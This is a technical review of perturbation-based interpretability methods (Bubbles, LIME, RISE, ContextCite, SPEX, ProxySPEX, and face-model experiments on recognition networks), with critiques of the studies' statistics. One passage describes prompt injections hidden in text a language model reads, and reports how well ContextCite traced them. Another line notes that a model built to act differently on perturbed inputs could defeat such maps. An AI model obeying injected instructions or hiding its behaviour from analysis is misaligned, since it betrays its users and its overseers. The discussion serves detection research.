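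*Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* used a similar technique on classifiers that distinguished voice recordings made before sleep loss from those made after. It made thousands of random changes to the input and averaged those that led to correct answers to produce a map. For the group as a whole, it repeated this with 50 classifiers, each fitted to a different selection of the data. The correlation between two classifiers' maps averaged only 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.34. If the correlations follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of them were negative.

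The average agreement was significantly above chance, but it is too weak for any single map to be a reliable list of the vocal signs of lost sleep. Some of the disagreement may come from the limited number of random changes rather than from differences between the classifiers. Making two maps of the same classifier, each with a new set of random changes, would show how much. If those two maps agreed closely, the classifiers must be using different features to do the same job.

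### LIME and RISE

Machine-learning researchers developed similar methods to explain a network's output for a single image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. LIME divides the image into regions of similar colour, then makes altered copies, each with a random selection of regions hidden. The same approach works on text, where LIME removes words instead of hiding regions.

Let z_ij be 1 if region j is visible in copy i and 0 if it is hidden, and let f_i be the network's score for that copy. LIME chooses the numbers β to minimise

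Σ_i π_i (f_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)²,

where π_i gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The result, β_j, estimates how much the score rises when region j is visible. The variant whose weights converge to the average gradient uses Gaussian noise in place of these removals.

In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow.

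Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced RISE in 2018 and tested it on two networks that were already a few years old, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have about 26 million and 138 million weights. RISE doesn't divide the picture into regions. It makes each mask M_i by switching the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarging the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shifting it by a random amount. After N masks, the importance of point p is

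S(p) = Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) M_i(p) / (N · E[M(p)]),

where f is the network's score for the class of interest. This is almost the same as the Bubbles formula, with the score in place of right or wrong. The other difference is in the denominator, where Bubbles adds up how visible the point actually was and RISE uses the expected amount.

With enough masks, the formula approaches

S(p) = E[f] + cov(f, M(p)) / E[M(p)].

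The first term is the same everywhere, so the pattern in the map comes entirely from the covariance between the mask and the score. RISE is therefore reverse correlation with a mask as the noise, although it came from machine learning. If the score is linear, the map has the same double blur as a Bubbles map.

If a network classifies every masked picture correctly, the Bubbles map equals 1 everywhere and doesn't show which parts matter, so the experimenter has to make the task harder by using fewer holes. RISE uses the network's score, so it can still detect a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 when an ear is hidden. But a Bubbles experiment usually combines many pictures to find what helps classify all of them, while RISE and LIME explain one picture at a time. To find what a network generally uses to recognise dogs, an experimenter would have to repeat RISE on many dog pictures and align the maps.

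LIME and RISE rank the regions in the same order if the score is linear and the regions are hidden independently. When the score isn't linear, their rankings can differ, because LIME gives more weight to copies with little hidden and RISE weights all masks equally. In the example of the two eyes, nearly complete copies almost always contain at least one eye, so LIME would give each eye less importance than RISE would.

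### What to put in the hidden parts

A standard network needs a value for every pixel, so hiding part of a picture means replacing its pixel values with others. If the score is linear with weights w, replacing pixel value x(p) with r(p) lowers the score by w(p)(x(p) − r(p)). The map therefore depends on how the picture differs from the fill. Hiding a dog's black nose with a black fill changes nothing, so the nose seems not to matter, but with a white fill it could appear to be the most important part of the picture.

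Grey avoids the extremes but has the same problem with grey objects. A blurred copy of the picture makes a less abrupt fill, but it leaves the coarse pattern in place, so the map shows only the importance of fine detail. It would miss most of what matters to a network that judges faces mainly by coarse patterns. Inpainting, in which another program fills the gap with plausible content based on the surroundings, produces the most natural pictures. But if the program replaces a hidden ear with a new one, the score may hardly change. The map then shows which parts the program could not reconstruct from the rest, and it depends on that program as well as on the network under test.

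A bad fill can also make the whole picture unlike the training data. Few training photographs have grey discs or rectangles over most of their area, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that networks move towards a default answer when inputs are unfamiliar. If this happens whenever more than half of the picture is hidden, most masks in a typical RISE experiment might produce nearly the same score whatever they reveal, and the map would depend on the few that hide the least. A network may also respond to the edge of a mask, for example by treating a sharp grey corner as part of an object. Soft edges, as in Bubbles, make this less likely at fine levels of detail.

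Many current vision models are transformers, which let an experimenter leave out some patches altogether instead of choosing a fill. The resulting input may still be unlike the model's training inputs, though less so for models such as DINOv3 that were trained to predict hidden patches. For other networks, the simplest check is to repeat the experiment with two or three fills and trust only the parts of the map that stay the same. No choice of fill guarantees an accurate map if someone has built the model to behave differently on perturbed inputs than on ordinary ones.

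### Testing an explanation with masked pictures

An experimenter can test a map of important pixels. If the network or person depends on the highlighted pixels, showing only those should preserve the answer, and hiding only those should change it. Gosselin and Schyns ran an early test of this kind, which Murray and Gold describe and criticise. People identified faces from the regions that the Bubbles map marked as useful about as well as they did from whole faces, and much worse from the remaining regions. But the experimenters had given all the pictures the same total contrast, so the useful regions had higher contrast when shown alone. And as with the two eyes, a set of regions can be sufficient even if people normally use only some of them.

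Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, proposed a stricter test that compares the pattern of errors as well as overall accuracy. If a mask keeps the information that people normally use, the pictures that are hard when complete should also be hard when masked. The researchers calculated accuracy on each picture with and without the mask, and called the correlation between the two across pictures "consistency".

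Participants saw a photograph for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it contained. For 40 of the photographs, the experimenters made Bubbles maps using 50 random masks per photograph, each with 20 holes. Showing every masked picture 18 times took about 36,000 trials, or 900 per photograph. In roughly 10,000 further trials, they showed people only the most useful parts of each picture, from the top 5% to the top 50%. For comparison, they also removed the background and showed only the object.

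People were right 93% of the time with the object alone and 83% of the time with the Bubbles masks at an 80% pixel budget, which seems to mean that 80% of the picture was hidden. Consistency was higher for Bubbles, at 0.56 compared with 0.38 for the object alone. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the Bubbles maps better explain how people recognise the photographs.

This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, when people are right 93% of the time, most pictures have nearly the same accuracy, and having so little variation may by itself lower the consistency. Showing the object-only pictures for less time, so that accuracy was the same in both conditions, would remove this problem. Second, a correlation across only 40 pictures typically varies by more than 0.1 from one set of pictures to another.

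Muzellec and colleagues then looked for a way to make maps with less computation. They used 11 network designs and 12 attribution methods, which calculate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. Maps of the same network made with different methods differed more than maps of separately trained networks made with the same method. A single map may therefore reflect the method more than the network. Part of this difference is expected, since some methods measure slopes and others measure the effect of removing a patch. A speckled map and a blocky one can also differ greatly pixel by pixel even when both highlight the same ear.

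To choose among the 12 methods, Muzellec and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked pixels in each map and showed the masked pictures to a second network. They reasoned that if two networks use similar features, a mask made from one should affect the other in a similar way. Noise Tunnel Saliency, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture as SmoothGrad does, had the best average agreement, with a correlation of 0.73. The gap was small, since the worst method, Deconvolution, had a correlation of 0.66.

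They then made masks from ConvNeXt, the network whose errors best matched people's, and showed the masked photographs to 56 people. With only 5% of the pixels visible, people were right 84% of the time. People were significantly more accurate with these masks than with Bubbles masks, but the advantage in consistency was uncertain (p = 0.07). The ConvNeXt masks also took much less work to make because they needed no Bubbles trials.

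The evidence that the choice of method matters to people is weaker than reported. Muzellec and colleagues compared ConvNeXt's answers to the masked photographs with people's answers to the complete ones, and report that Noise Tunnel Saliency gave a better match than Deconvolution (p = 0.009). But the test statistic they give, t = 1.888 with five degrees of freedom, corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.06. A similar comparison with two monkeys and a different network also favoured Noise Tunnel Saliency, and its reported p of 0.019 is consistent with its test statistic.

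Masks can also reveal information through their shape. If a map highlights exactly the pixels of a dog, the visible area is dog-shaped, and a person could name the animal from its outline even if the pixels inside were scrambled. To test for this, an experimenter could fill the visible area with a uniform colour and measure how often people still choose correctly. Moving the same mask to another part of the picture would show how much of the accuracy depends on revealing the right pixels.

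## Dropping random sentences from a language model's input

Researchers perturb text by removing random parts of it, as Bubbles and RISE do with pictures, because a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and no token on the list is a small step away from "Boston". An experimenter with full access to the model could add Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent each token inside it. However, the result would usually match no text that anyone could write, and an online service that accepts only text could not receive it.

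LIME had already removed words from short texts. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) removed sentences from the longer material that a language model often receives along with a question, such as a news article or several web pages, to find which sentences caused the answer. These may differ from the sentences that support it, since a model can misread a sentence and give an answer that nothing in the text supports.

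### A sparse fit to random removals

The model first answers the question with the full text. ContextCite then makes shortened copies of the text, keeping each sentence with probability one half. For each copy, it calculates the probability p that the model would give exactly the same answer. It does this without generating new text, since one pass over the original answer gives the probability of each token in turn, and p is the product of these probabilities.

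Since p cannot go below 0 or above 1, ContextCite converts it to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. Write y_i for the logit with copy i, and let v_ij be 1 if copy i contains sentence j and 0 if it doesn't. ContextCite chooses a constant b and weights w_j to minimise

Σ_i (y_i − b − Σ_j w_j v_ij)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

The second sum penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Statisticians call this method the LASSO. With enough copies and no penalty, w_j would be the average logit with sentence j minus the average without it. The same subtraction produces a classification image.

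An ordinary regression on a text of 98 sentences needs at least 99 copies to determine its weights. ContextCite used 32 for a text of that length in an example about the weather in Antarctica. Fewer copies are enough because most answers depend on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly as k log d, so going from 98 sentences to 980 would require only about 50% more copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 copies on texts that averaged between 32 and 166 sentences, depending on the dataset. They found 32 sufficient, although more copies could improve the weights. By their estimate, explaining an answer this way takes 32 times as much computation as generating it.

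ContextCite tested the weights on new random removals. It predicted the effect of each removal by adding up the weights of the remaining sentences, then calculated the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including the model's attention weights, its gradients, and dropping one sentence at a time. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had nearly all the influence, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The predictions were less accurate when the pieces were single words, perhaps because words depend more strongly on one another.

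The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Additional tests used Mistral-7B, and a smaller set used Llama-3-70B. All four are open models released in 2023 and 2024.

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in text the model will read. It provides a known answer to check against, like the triggers that Borji and Lin planted in image classifiers. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest weight in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks found by an optimisation program, so the paper's headline figure of more than 95% is too high for that model.

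One of the misses was arguably correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the most weight to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the injected text.

ContextCite can also miss a source that acts through an earlier part of the answer. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the age follows from the model's own previous sentence, so removing the birth date from the source text may hardly affect the age. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses a similar problem in long conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to earlier messages and then tracing those messages too. This improved every measure of ContextCite's accuracy for all four models tested. In one of the datasets, the median conversation had 77 sentences but the fit used only 64 removals. This is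 a better ratio of removals to sentences than in the Antarctica example, but a sparse fit will leave out real sources if an agent's reply draws on many sentences.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate model in advance instead of making a new fit for every answer. One of its checks compares the surrogate's ranking of sentences with Gemini-2.5-Flash's ratings of how informative they are. Agreement shows that the ranking looks sensible, but this is weaker evidence than accurately predicting the effects of new sentence removals.

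### When either sentence is enough

Suppose two sentences, A and B, are relevant to a question. In one text, both state the same fact, so either is enough. In another, the question is where a film's director was born. A names the director and B gives the director's birthplace, so the model needs both. Let the response be 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

| Sentences kept | Either is enough | Both are needed |
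|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the experimenter keeps each sentence half the time, the four rows are equally common. When either sentence is enough, the response averages 1 with A and 0.5 without it, so A gets a weight of 0.5. When both are needed, the averages are 0.5 and 0, so A's weight is again 0.5. The same is true of B. The two linear fits differ only in their constant, which ContextCite does not include in its scores. Testing the fits on new removals does not distinguish the two cases either, because each fit explains two thirds of the variation in the responses and has a rank correlation of 0.82 with them.

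The difference lies in the interaction, which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. This is 0 − 1 = −1 when either sentence is enough and 1 − 0 = +1 when both are needed. If a and b are ½ for a kept sentence and −½ for a dropped one, the responses in the two cases are exactly

0.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b − ab and 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + ab.

As with the squared response to noise, the experimenter has to look at pairs to find what the averages miss.

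The weights are equal only because the experimenter keeps exactly half of the sentences. If each sentence is kept with probability q, A's weight is 1 − q when either sentence is enough and q when both are needed. Keeping 90% would give weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which separates the cases but makes two sentences that both state the answer look unimportant. Dropping one sentence at a time is the extreme case, where A's effect is 0 when either sentence is enough and 1 when both are needed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate all these one-at-a-time effects, but even the exact effects would be zero for two sentences that both state the answer.

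More repetition shrinks the weights further. If m sentences state the same fact and each is kept half the time, each one matters only when the other m − 1 are missing, so its weight is 1/2^(m−1). With five such sentences, each gets a weight of about 0.06, and the LASSO penalty may reduce all five to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear fit is most likely to fail when information is repeated.

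The model's memory can have the same effect, and the experimenter cannot remove it. If a model learned a fact in training, dropping the sentence that states it may change nothing, even if the model relied on that sentence when it was present. This could be common. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer came from the text or from memory. When either source alone was enough to produce the answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the text.

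### Interactions among hundreds of pieces

A text of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five, too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the few that matter. They write the response as a sum with one coefficient, F(T), for every possible set T of pieces:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where S is the set of pieces that remain and |S∩T| is the number of them that belong to T. For sentences A and B together, F is −¼ when either is enough and +¼ when both are needed, a quarter of the interaction in each case.

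With 100 pieces, the sum has 2^100 terms, but SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It chooses which pieces to remove so that it can calculate the total of the coefficients in each of 256 groups, and it repeats this with three different groupings. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the group's total roughly equals that coefficient. SPEX still has to identify which set of pieces the coefficient belongs to.

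SPEX identifies the set of pieces behind a coefficient by reversing a fixed selection of pieces in every copy, so that kept pieces drop out and dropped ones return. The coefficient changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of pieces from its set, so each reversal shows whether that number is odd or even. Seven well-chosen selections can identify one piece among 100, and about 35 can identify a set of up to five. The selections come from an error-correcting code, like those engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, so SPEX can tolerate some wrong signs, especially for smaller sets. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other groupings, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group.

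The number of model calls is about 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n for n pieces, or roughly 25,000 for 100 pieces and 38,000 for 1,000. It grows slowly with length but is already very high at 100 pieces.

Kang, Butler and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two sets of reading questions with Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how well each method could predict the variation in the model's response to 10,000 new random removals. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each piece a single weight. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive weights, while SPEX identified the two words as a pair.

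For one question with 128 sentences of source text, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations only list the sentences, while SPEX describes how they combine. A match therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but it doesn't test whether the interaction is right.

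Kang, Butler and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. When asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". The researchers take this as a sign that the model may be overfitted to the familiar puzzle. That is plausible, but the interaction shows only that these words together favoured the wrong answer. Replacing "trolley" with "cart" would be a simple further test.

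The sign of an interaction can be interpreted only alongside the weights of the separate pieces, because a negative interaction can mean different things. For a picture of a dog with a basketball, SPEX found negative interactions between parts of the dog, which suggests that one part can stand in for another, as with the repeated sentences. But in the trolley problem, the word "trolley" already counted against the correct answer on its own.

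*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) divides a model's response into AND interactions, which need every piece to be present, and OR interactions, which need at least one. A typical input yields 50 to 150 interactions. The same response can often be written with either type, because "A or B" equals A + B − AB. The method therefore looks for the version with the fewest terms.

### A cheaper search

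Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for 100 pieces. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, needs about a tenth as many. They noticed that large interactions rarely occur alone. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, when a set of pieces had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the sets made by removing one piece from it.

ProxySPEX makes random removals and fits gradient-boosted trees to the responses. These are small decision trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and they are good at building large interactions from smaller ones. The trees can be converted exactly into the coefficients F(T), and keeping about 200 of these preserves nearly all the accuracy. On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the responses to new removals about 15 to 25% better than the LASSO. The LASSO stopped improving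 as the number of calls grew, because its formula leaves out some interactions regardless of how much data it is fitted to.

A tenth of SPEX's model calls is still far more than ContextCite's 32. For an input of n pieces, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n removals, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 pieces and up to 37,000 for a review of 512 words. The models were also small. For the reading questions, the paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion.

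The trees rely on smaller interactions to find larger ones. They performed poorly in a simulation with ten five-way interactions and none of the smaller ones. The two-sentence examples would cause no difficulty, because A and B each have a weight of their own. But if a model gave an answer only when exactly one of the two was present, both weights would be zero, and the trees would have little information for finding the pair.

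### From sentences to the inside of the model

Because the experimenter chooses the removals at random, a reliable weight shows that removing the sentence changed the probability of this answer, on average over the other removals. Some of that change can come from a side effect on the remaining sentences. If a text introduces Charlie in one sentence and calls him "he" in the next, deleting the introduction may make "he" refer to someone else. SPEX replaces missing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a special mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input off-distribution, but this is doubtful for the many language models that never saw such a token in training.

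The weights also don't show what the model did with a sentence. A model could answer the question about the film director by looking up the birthplace of the person named in A, or by picking the only city mentioned in B. Either way, it might need both sentences, perhaps because it declines to answer when no director is named. The interaction would then be +1 for both procedures. Butler and colleagues describe ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, and leave it to other methods to find how the model computes with them.

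Butler and colleagues applied the same procedure to parts of a model. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. They switched off a random subset of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions, repeating this 5,000 times. When they used the results to choose which heads to keep, the reduced model did better on the remaining 111 questions than one pruned with the LASSO. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers. The procedure identifies heads that the model needs for such questions, but a head can carry different information for different inputs. To find out what a head carried from a particular sentence, an experimenter would have to examine its activity while the model reads that sentence.

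## Varying the shape and texture of generated faces in a recognition network

Noise, masks and deletions damage the input, so a network's output may reflect the damage rather than how the network normally works. A generative parametric model can change a face without visible damage. For example, if an experimenter widens the jaw of a 3D face and renders it again, the new image is as clean as the original.

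Psychologists at the University of Glasgow had already built such a model for experiments with people. Xu, Zhan and colleagues used it in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) to train a face-recognition network and then find which properties of a face the network relied on.

### From scanned faces to random ones

The model is built from 3D scans of real people. Xu and colleagues used a version with 872 scans. Each scan has a shape, which is a set of points on the surface of the face with three coordinates each, and a texture, which is a flat picture of the skin that the program wraps around the shape. *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* (2021) used a version with 467 scans, in which the shape has 4,735 points (14,205 numbers) and the texture has 800×600 colour pixels (1.44 million numbers).

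Many of the differences between two scans come from age, sex and ethnicity, so the next step is to separate these from what is individual. A linear model predicts every coordinate from the three factors and their interactions. In the notation of *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (2021), with the subscripts left out, this is

S = XA + E.

Each row of S is one scanned face, and the corresponding row of X records that person's age, sex and ethnicity. A contains the fitted effects of these variables, and E contains the residuals. Texture has a separate model of the same form.

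Schyns and colleagues give the example of Mary, a 36-year-old white woman. The model represents her face as the average face of all 36-year-old white women plus a component unique to her. Suppose the tip of her nose stands out 2 millimetres further than average. Adding this difference and all her others to the average face for men of her age would produce a male version of her.

These individual differences tend to go together. For example, someone with a prominent nose tip probably has a high bridge as well. Principal component analysis finds the pattern of changes across the whole face that accounts for the most variation in E, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. A weighted sum of these patterns can reproduce any of the scanned people, and the weights, called coefficients, describe the person. To create a new person, the program draws random coefficients,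 uses them to weight the patterns, and adds the sum to the average for the chosen age, sex and ethnicity. Because shape and texture have separate coefficients, an experimenter can change either one without changing the other.

### A network that knew 2,000 invented people

Xu and colleagues drew 500 random sets of coefficients and added each set to four average faces, one for each combination of two sexes and two ethnic groups, which gave 2,000 identities. They rendered every identity at three ages, with seven expressions, from 25 angles and with light from 25 directions, for a total of 26.25 million pictures. They trained a ten-layer ResNet on a random 60% of the pictures to identify the person shown. Its layer sizes imply about six million weights, which was small even in 2018.

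The network identified the person correctly in over 99.9% of the other 10.5 million pictures. However, because the pictures were split at random, almost every test picture closely resembled some in the training set, such as pictures of the same person with the same expression and slightly different lighting. Xu, Garrod and colleagues (2018), in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, trained the same design on a narrower range of pictures of each person. Accuracy fell steeply when the network was trained on a person's face only at 15 and 30 degrees and tested on it from the front or the other side. It fell only slightly when the training angles lay between the test angles.

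### Changing the shape or the texture

For each of two identities out of the 2,000, Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 faces that varied only in shape and 10,000 that varied only in texture. To vary the shape, they added Gaussian noise to the shape coefficients, at 0.8 of the size of the coefficients that defined the person. They varied the texture in the same way.

The network identified 100% of the faces with altered shapes. For altered textures, the paper reports "a performance drop ~55%" but does not give the accuracy itself. The literal meaning is that accuracy fell to about 45%, but the phrase might mean that it fell to about 55%. The conclusion is the same either way, since both figures are far below 100% and far above the 0.05% expected by chance.

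Xu and colleagues then raised the shape noise to five times the size of the coefficients, which produced grotesque faces. The network still gave the original name to 97% of the 1,000 distorted faces for one identity and 94% for the other. People, by contrast, rely more on shape than on texture, according to earlier studies that Xu and colleagues cite.

The training pictures may explain why the network relies more on texture than on shape. Each identity's shape coefficients always occurred with the same texture coefficients, so either set was enough to identify the person. Texture was probably the steadier cue, because expressions change the shape of a face and turning the head changes its outline. Once the network could identify everyone from texture, learning shape as well would have helped little. Training a second network of the same design on pictures in which each person's texture varies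 randomly would show whether it can learn to use shape when texture no longer identifies the person.

The test with altered textures is better evidence that the network relies on texture than the test with grotesque faces, although the grotesque faces are more striking. The network must match every image to a known identity, and a badly distorted shape still contains traces of the original. Suppose that the model has about 870 shape components, all equally variable, and that an ideal observer compares the distorted coefficients with the 500 sets used in training. Even with the strongest noise, the correct set would beat any one rival by about four standard deviations, so this observer would choose correctly about 99% of the time from shape alone. No network could read the coefficients from a picture that precisely, so the unchanged texture is still the likelier explanation for the 97% and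 94%. In the test with altered textures, the intact shape would have been enough to identify the person, yet the network failed on roughly half of the faces.

A noise level of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing for shape and texture. Shape noise may move a few edges slightly while texture noise recolours the whole face, so part of the difference could come from how much each changes the picture. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the much stronger shape noise.

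Clean pictures can also fall outside the training distribution. Adding independent noise makes the coefficients larger on average, so faces with noise of 0.8 lie about 1.3 times as far from the average face as the training faces do. The grotesque faces lie about five times as far.

### Why pixel noise cannot separate the two

A row of four pixels that crosses the edge of a jaw might have brightness values of (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), where the first two pixels show skin and the last two show a dark background. If the jaw becomes one pixel narrower, the row changes to (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A dark mark on the outermost pixel of skin would produce the same row. A classification image from pixel noise can show that the network responds to the second pixel, but not whether it treats a darker pixel there as a narrower jaw or as a mark on the skin.

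More trials would not help distinguish a shape change from a texture change, because the difference appears only across many pixels at once. Narrowing the jaw, for example, shifts the whole edge in a coordinated way, which independent pixel noise almost never does.

An experimenter who has both the pixel weights and a face model could combine them. The effect of a small change in a shape coefficient c on the response f is

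∂f/∂c = Σ_p (∂f/∂I(p)) (∂I(p)/∂c),

where I(p) is the brightness of pixel p. The network supplies the first factor and the face model the second. But this requires the face model that pixel noise was supposed to do without, and it holds only for small changes.

Masks also fail to separate shape from texture. Xu, Garrod and colleagues tested their network with Bubbles, running 12,000 trials for each of ten different numbers of holes, and found that the network used details of the eyebrows and nose as well as coarser information from the whole face. But a hole over an eyebrow reveals both its colour and its position. Removing the two finest of five levels of detail cut accuracy on front views from 100% to 16%, but this blurring softens both outlines and skin markings.

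### Mutual information between a feature and the score

To find out which parts of the shape and texture mattered, Xu and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each feature S, which was either the position of a point or the colour of a texture pixel, and the network's score R for the correct person. The definition is

MI(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S,R),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(S,R) is the entropy of the two together. Suppose the jaw is wide on half of the trials and narrow on the rest, and the score is either high or low. If the score is high exactly when the jaw is wide, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the score is high on 75% of trials with a wide jaw and 25% of trials with a narrow one, it is 0.19 bits. If the two are unrelated, it is zero.

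Entropy is hard to estimate for real positions and scores because they can take any value. Xu and colleagues therefore used Gaussian-copula mutual information, which ranks the values of each variable, converts the ranks to values that follow a bell curve, and applies the formula for Gaussian variables. For two single numbers, this formula is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation after the conversion. The result is a lower bound on the true mutual information.

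The shortcut makes the method closer to ordinary regression than its name suggests. It handles any relation that steadily rises or falls, even if it is curved, but like regression it gives zero for a squared response. This could matter a great deal in face recognition, because if a network has learned exactly where someone's chin should be, its score will fall whether noise moves the chin up or down, and the two effects will cancel. The maps are therefore biased towards features that raise the score when changed in one direction and lower it when changed in the other.

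For the first identity, the maps highlighted the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead, and the texture around the mouth. For the second, they highlighted the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead. The highlighted features for each identity stayed the same across the five viewpoints tested.

The shape features are diagnostic only in a weak sense. At this noise level, changing the shape never changed the name the network gave, so the maps show only which points altered the score. Mutual information also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If one feature shifts the score slightly and nothing else varies, that feature predicts the score perfectly and its mutual information is high. Because shape and texture varied in separate sets of pictures, a shape map could look as strong as a texture map even if shape hardly affected the score.

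Each principal component changes the whole face, so points on the face also move together. The forehead might appear in a map only because the components that move it also move the jaw. Correlated noise causes the same distortion in an ordinary classification image.

The experimenter can avoid this by relating the score to the coefficients, which vary independently, and then drawing the combined result as a face. At the earlier estimate of 16 trials per value for a graded score, about 870 coefficients would need 14,000 trials, while white noise on a 256×256 colour picture would need more than three million. Xu and colleagues had 10,000 trials for each identity and viewpoint, so this analysis was feasible.

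### Redundancy in a hidden layer

A hidden layer can carry information that has no effect on the network's output. Xu and colleagues looked for such information in the embedding layer (their "layer 9.5"), which comes just before the output. They summarised its activity with principal components and analysed the first six, which accounted for 26% to 30% of the variation.

For each component L, they calculated its mutual information with every feature of the face. They then calculated the redundancy, which is the information about the feature that the component and the score both carry:

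Red(S;L;R) = MI(S;L) + MI(S;R) − MI(S;R,L).

The last term is the information that the score and the component together provide about the feature. If they provide the same information, the first two terms include it twice and the last term includes it once, so subtracting the last term leaves the shared part. In the table, the jaw, the component and the score each have two equally likely values.

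| Relation | MI(S;L) | MI(S;R) | MI(S;R,L) | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The component and the score both follow the jaw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the component follows the jaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The score is high when the jaw and an unrelated component match | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, neither the component nor the score alone reveals anything about the jaw, but together they reveal it completely. The formula subtracts this joint information, called synergy, from the shared information. A value of zero can therefore mean that both are zero, or that they are equal and cancel.

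Xu and colleagues found that the six components carried many shape and texture features, but shared only some of them with the score. The shared shape features were mainly in the second component for both identities. The shared texture features were mainly in the first component for the first identity and in the third component for the second identity.

A component can have positive redundancy even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose two components vary with the jaw, but the score depends on only one of them. The unused component would still have a redundancy of 1 bit, because it carries the same information as the score. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change each component directly and see whether the score changes.

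An even simpler check is possible in this layer because the output is a weighted sum of the layer's units. Anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how much each component adds to the score, including the components beyond the first six, which account for most of the layer's variation and may contribute a good deal to the answer. Redundancy is more useful in earlier layers, where several nonlinear steps lie between a component and the output.

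### Shape, texture and the angle of the head

The same layer's representation of shape appeared to depend on viewpoint, but its representation of texture did not. Xu and colleagues drew this conclusion after comparing the layer's activity for 50,000 shape variations of each identity, 10,000 at each of five viewing angles. Faces at the same angle produced more similar activity than faces at different angles. With 50,000 texture variations, the angle made no visible difference.

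A simpler explanation is that the noise scatters the activity around that of the original face more in one set than in the other. Both sets show the same person at the same five angles and would be identical without noise, so turning the head must change the activity for the original face in the same way in both.

Suppose turning the head shifts the activity by 1 unit, shape noise scatters it by 0.2 units, and texture noise scatters it by 5. The shape variations would form a separate cluster for each angle, while the texture variations for different angles would overlap almost completely. A strong response to texture could therefore produce this pattern even if the network had no separate code for shape or texture. Comparing the average activity at each angle in the two sets would help distinguish these explanations, since averaging removes most of the scatter.

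### How far the result extends

Xu and colleagues analysed only two of the 2,000 identities. Different features affected the score for each, and the same may be true of the other identities. The preference for texture is also a result from only one network, which was not trained on photographs.

Training on generated faces can change what a network learns. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* compared a network trained to identify people from photographs with one trained to identify people generated by a different 3D face model. On front views chosen to make the networks disagree, the network trained on photographs matched people's similarity judgments more closely, even though the test faces were generated. On randomly chosen faces at different angles, the network trained on generated faces matched them more closely.

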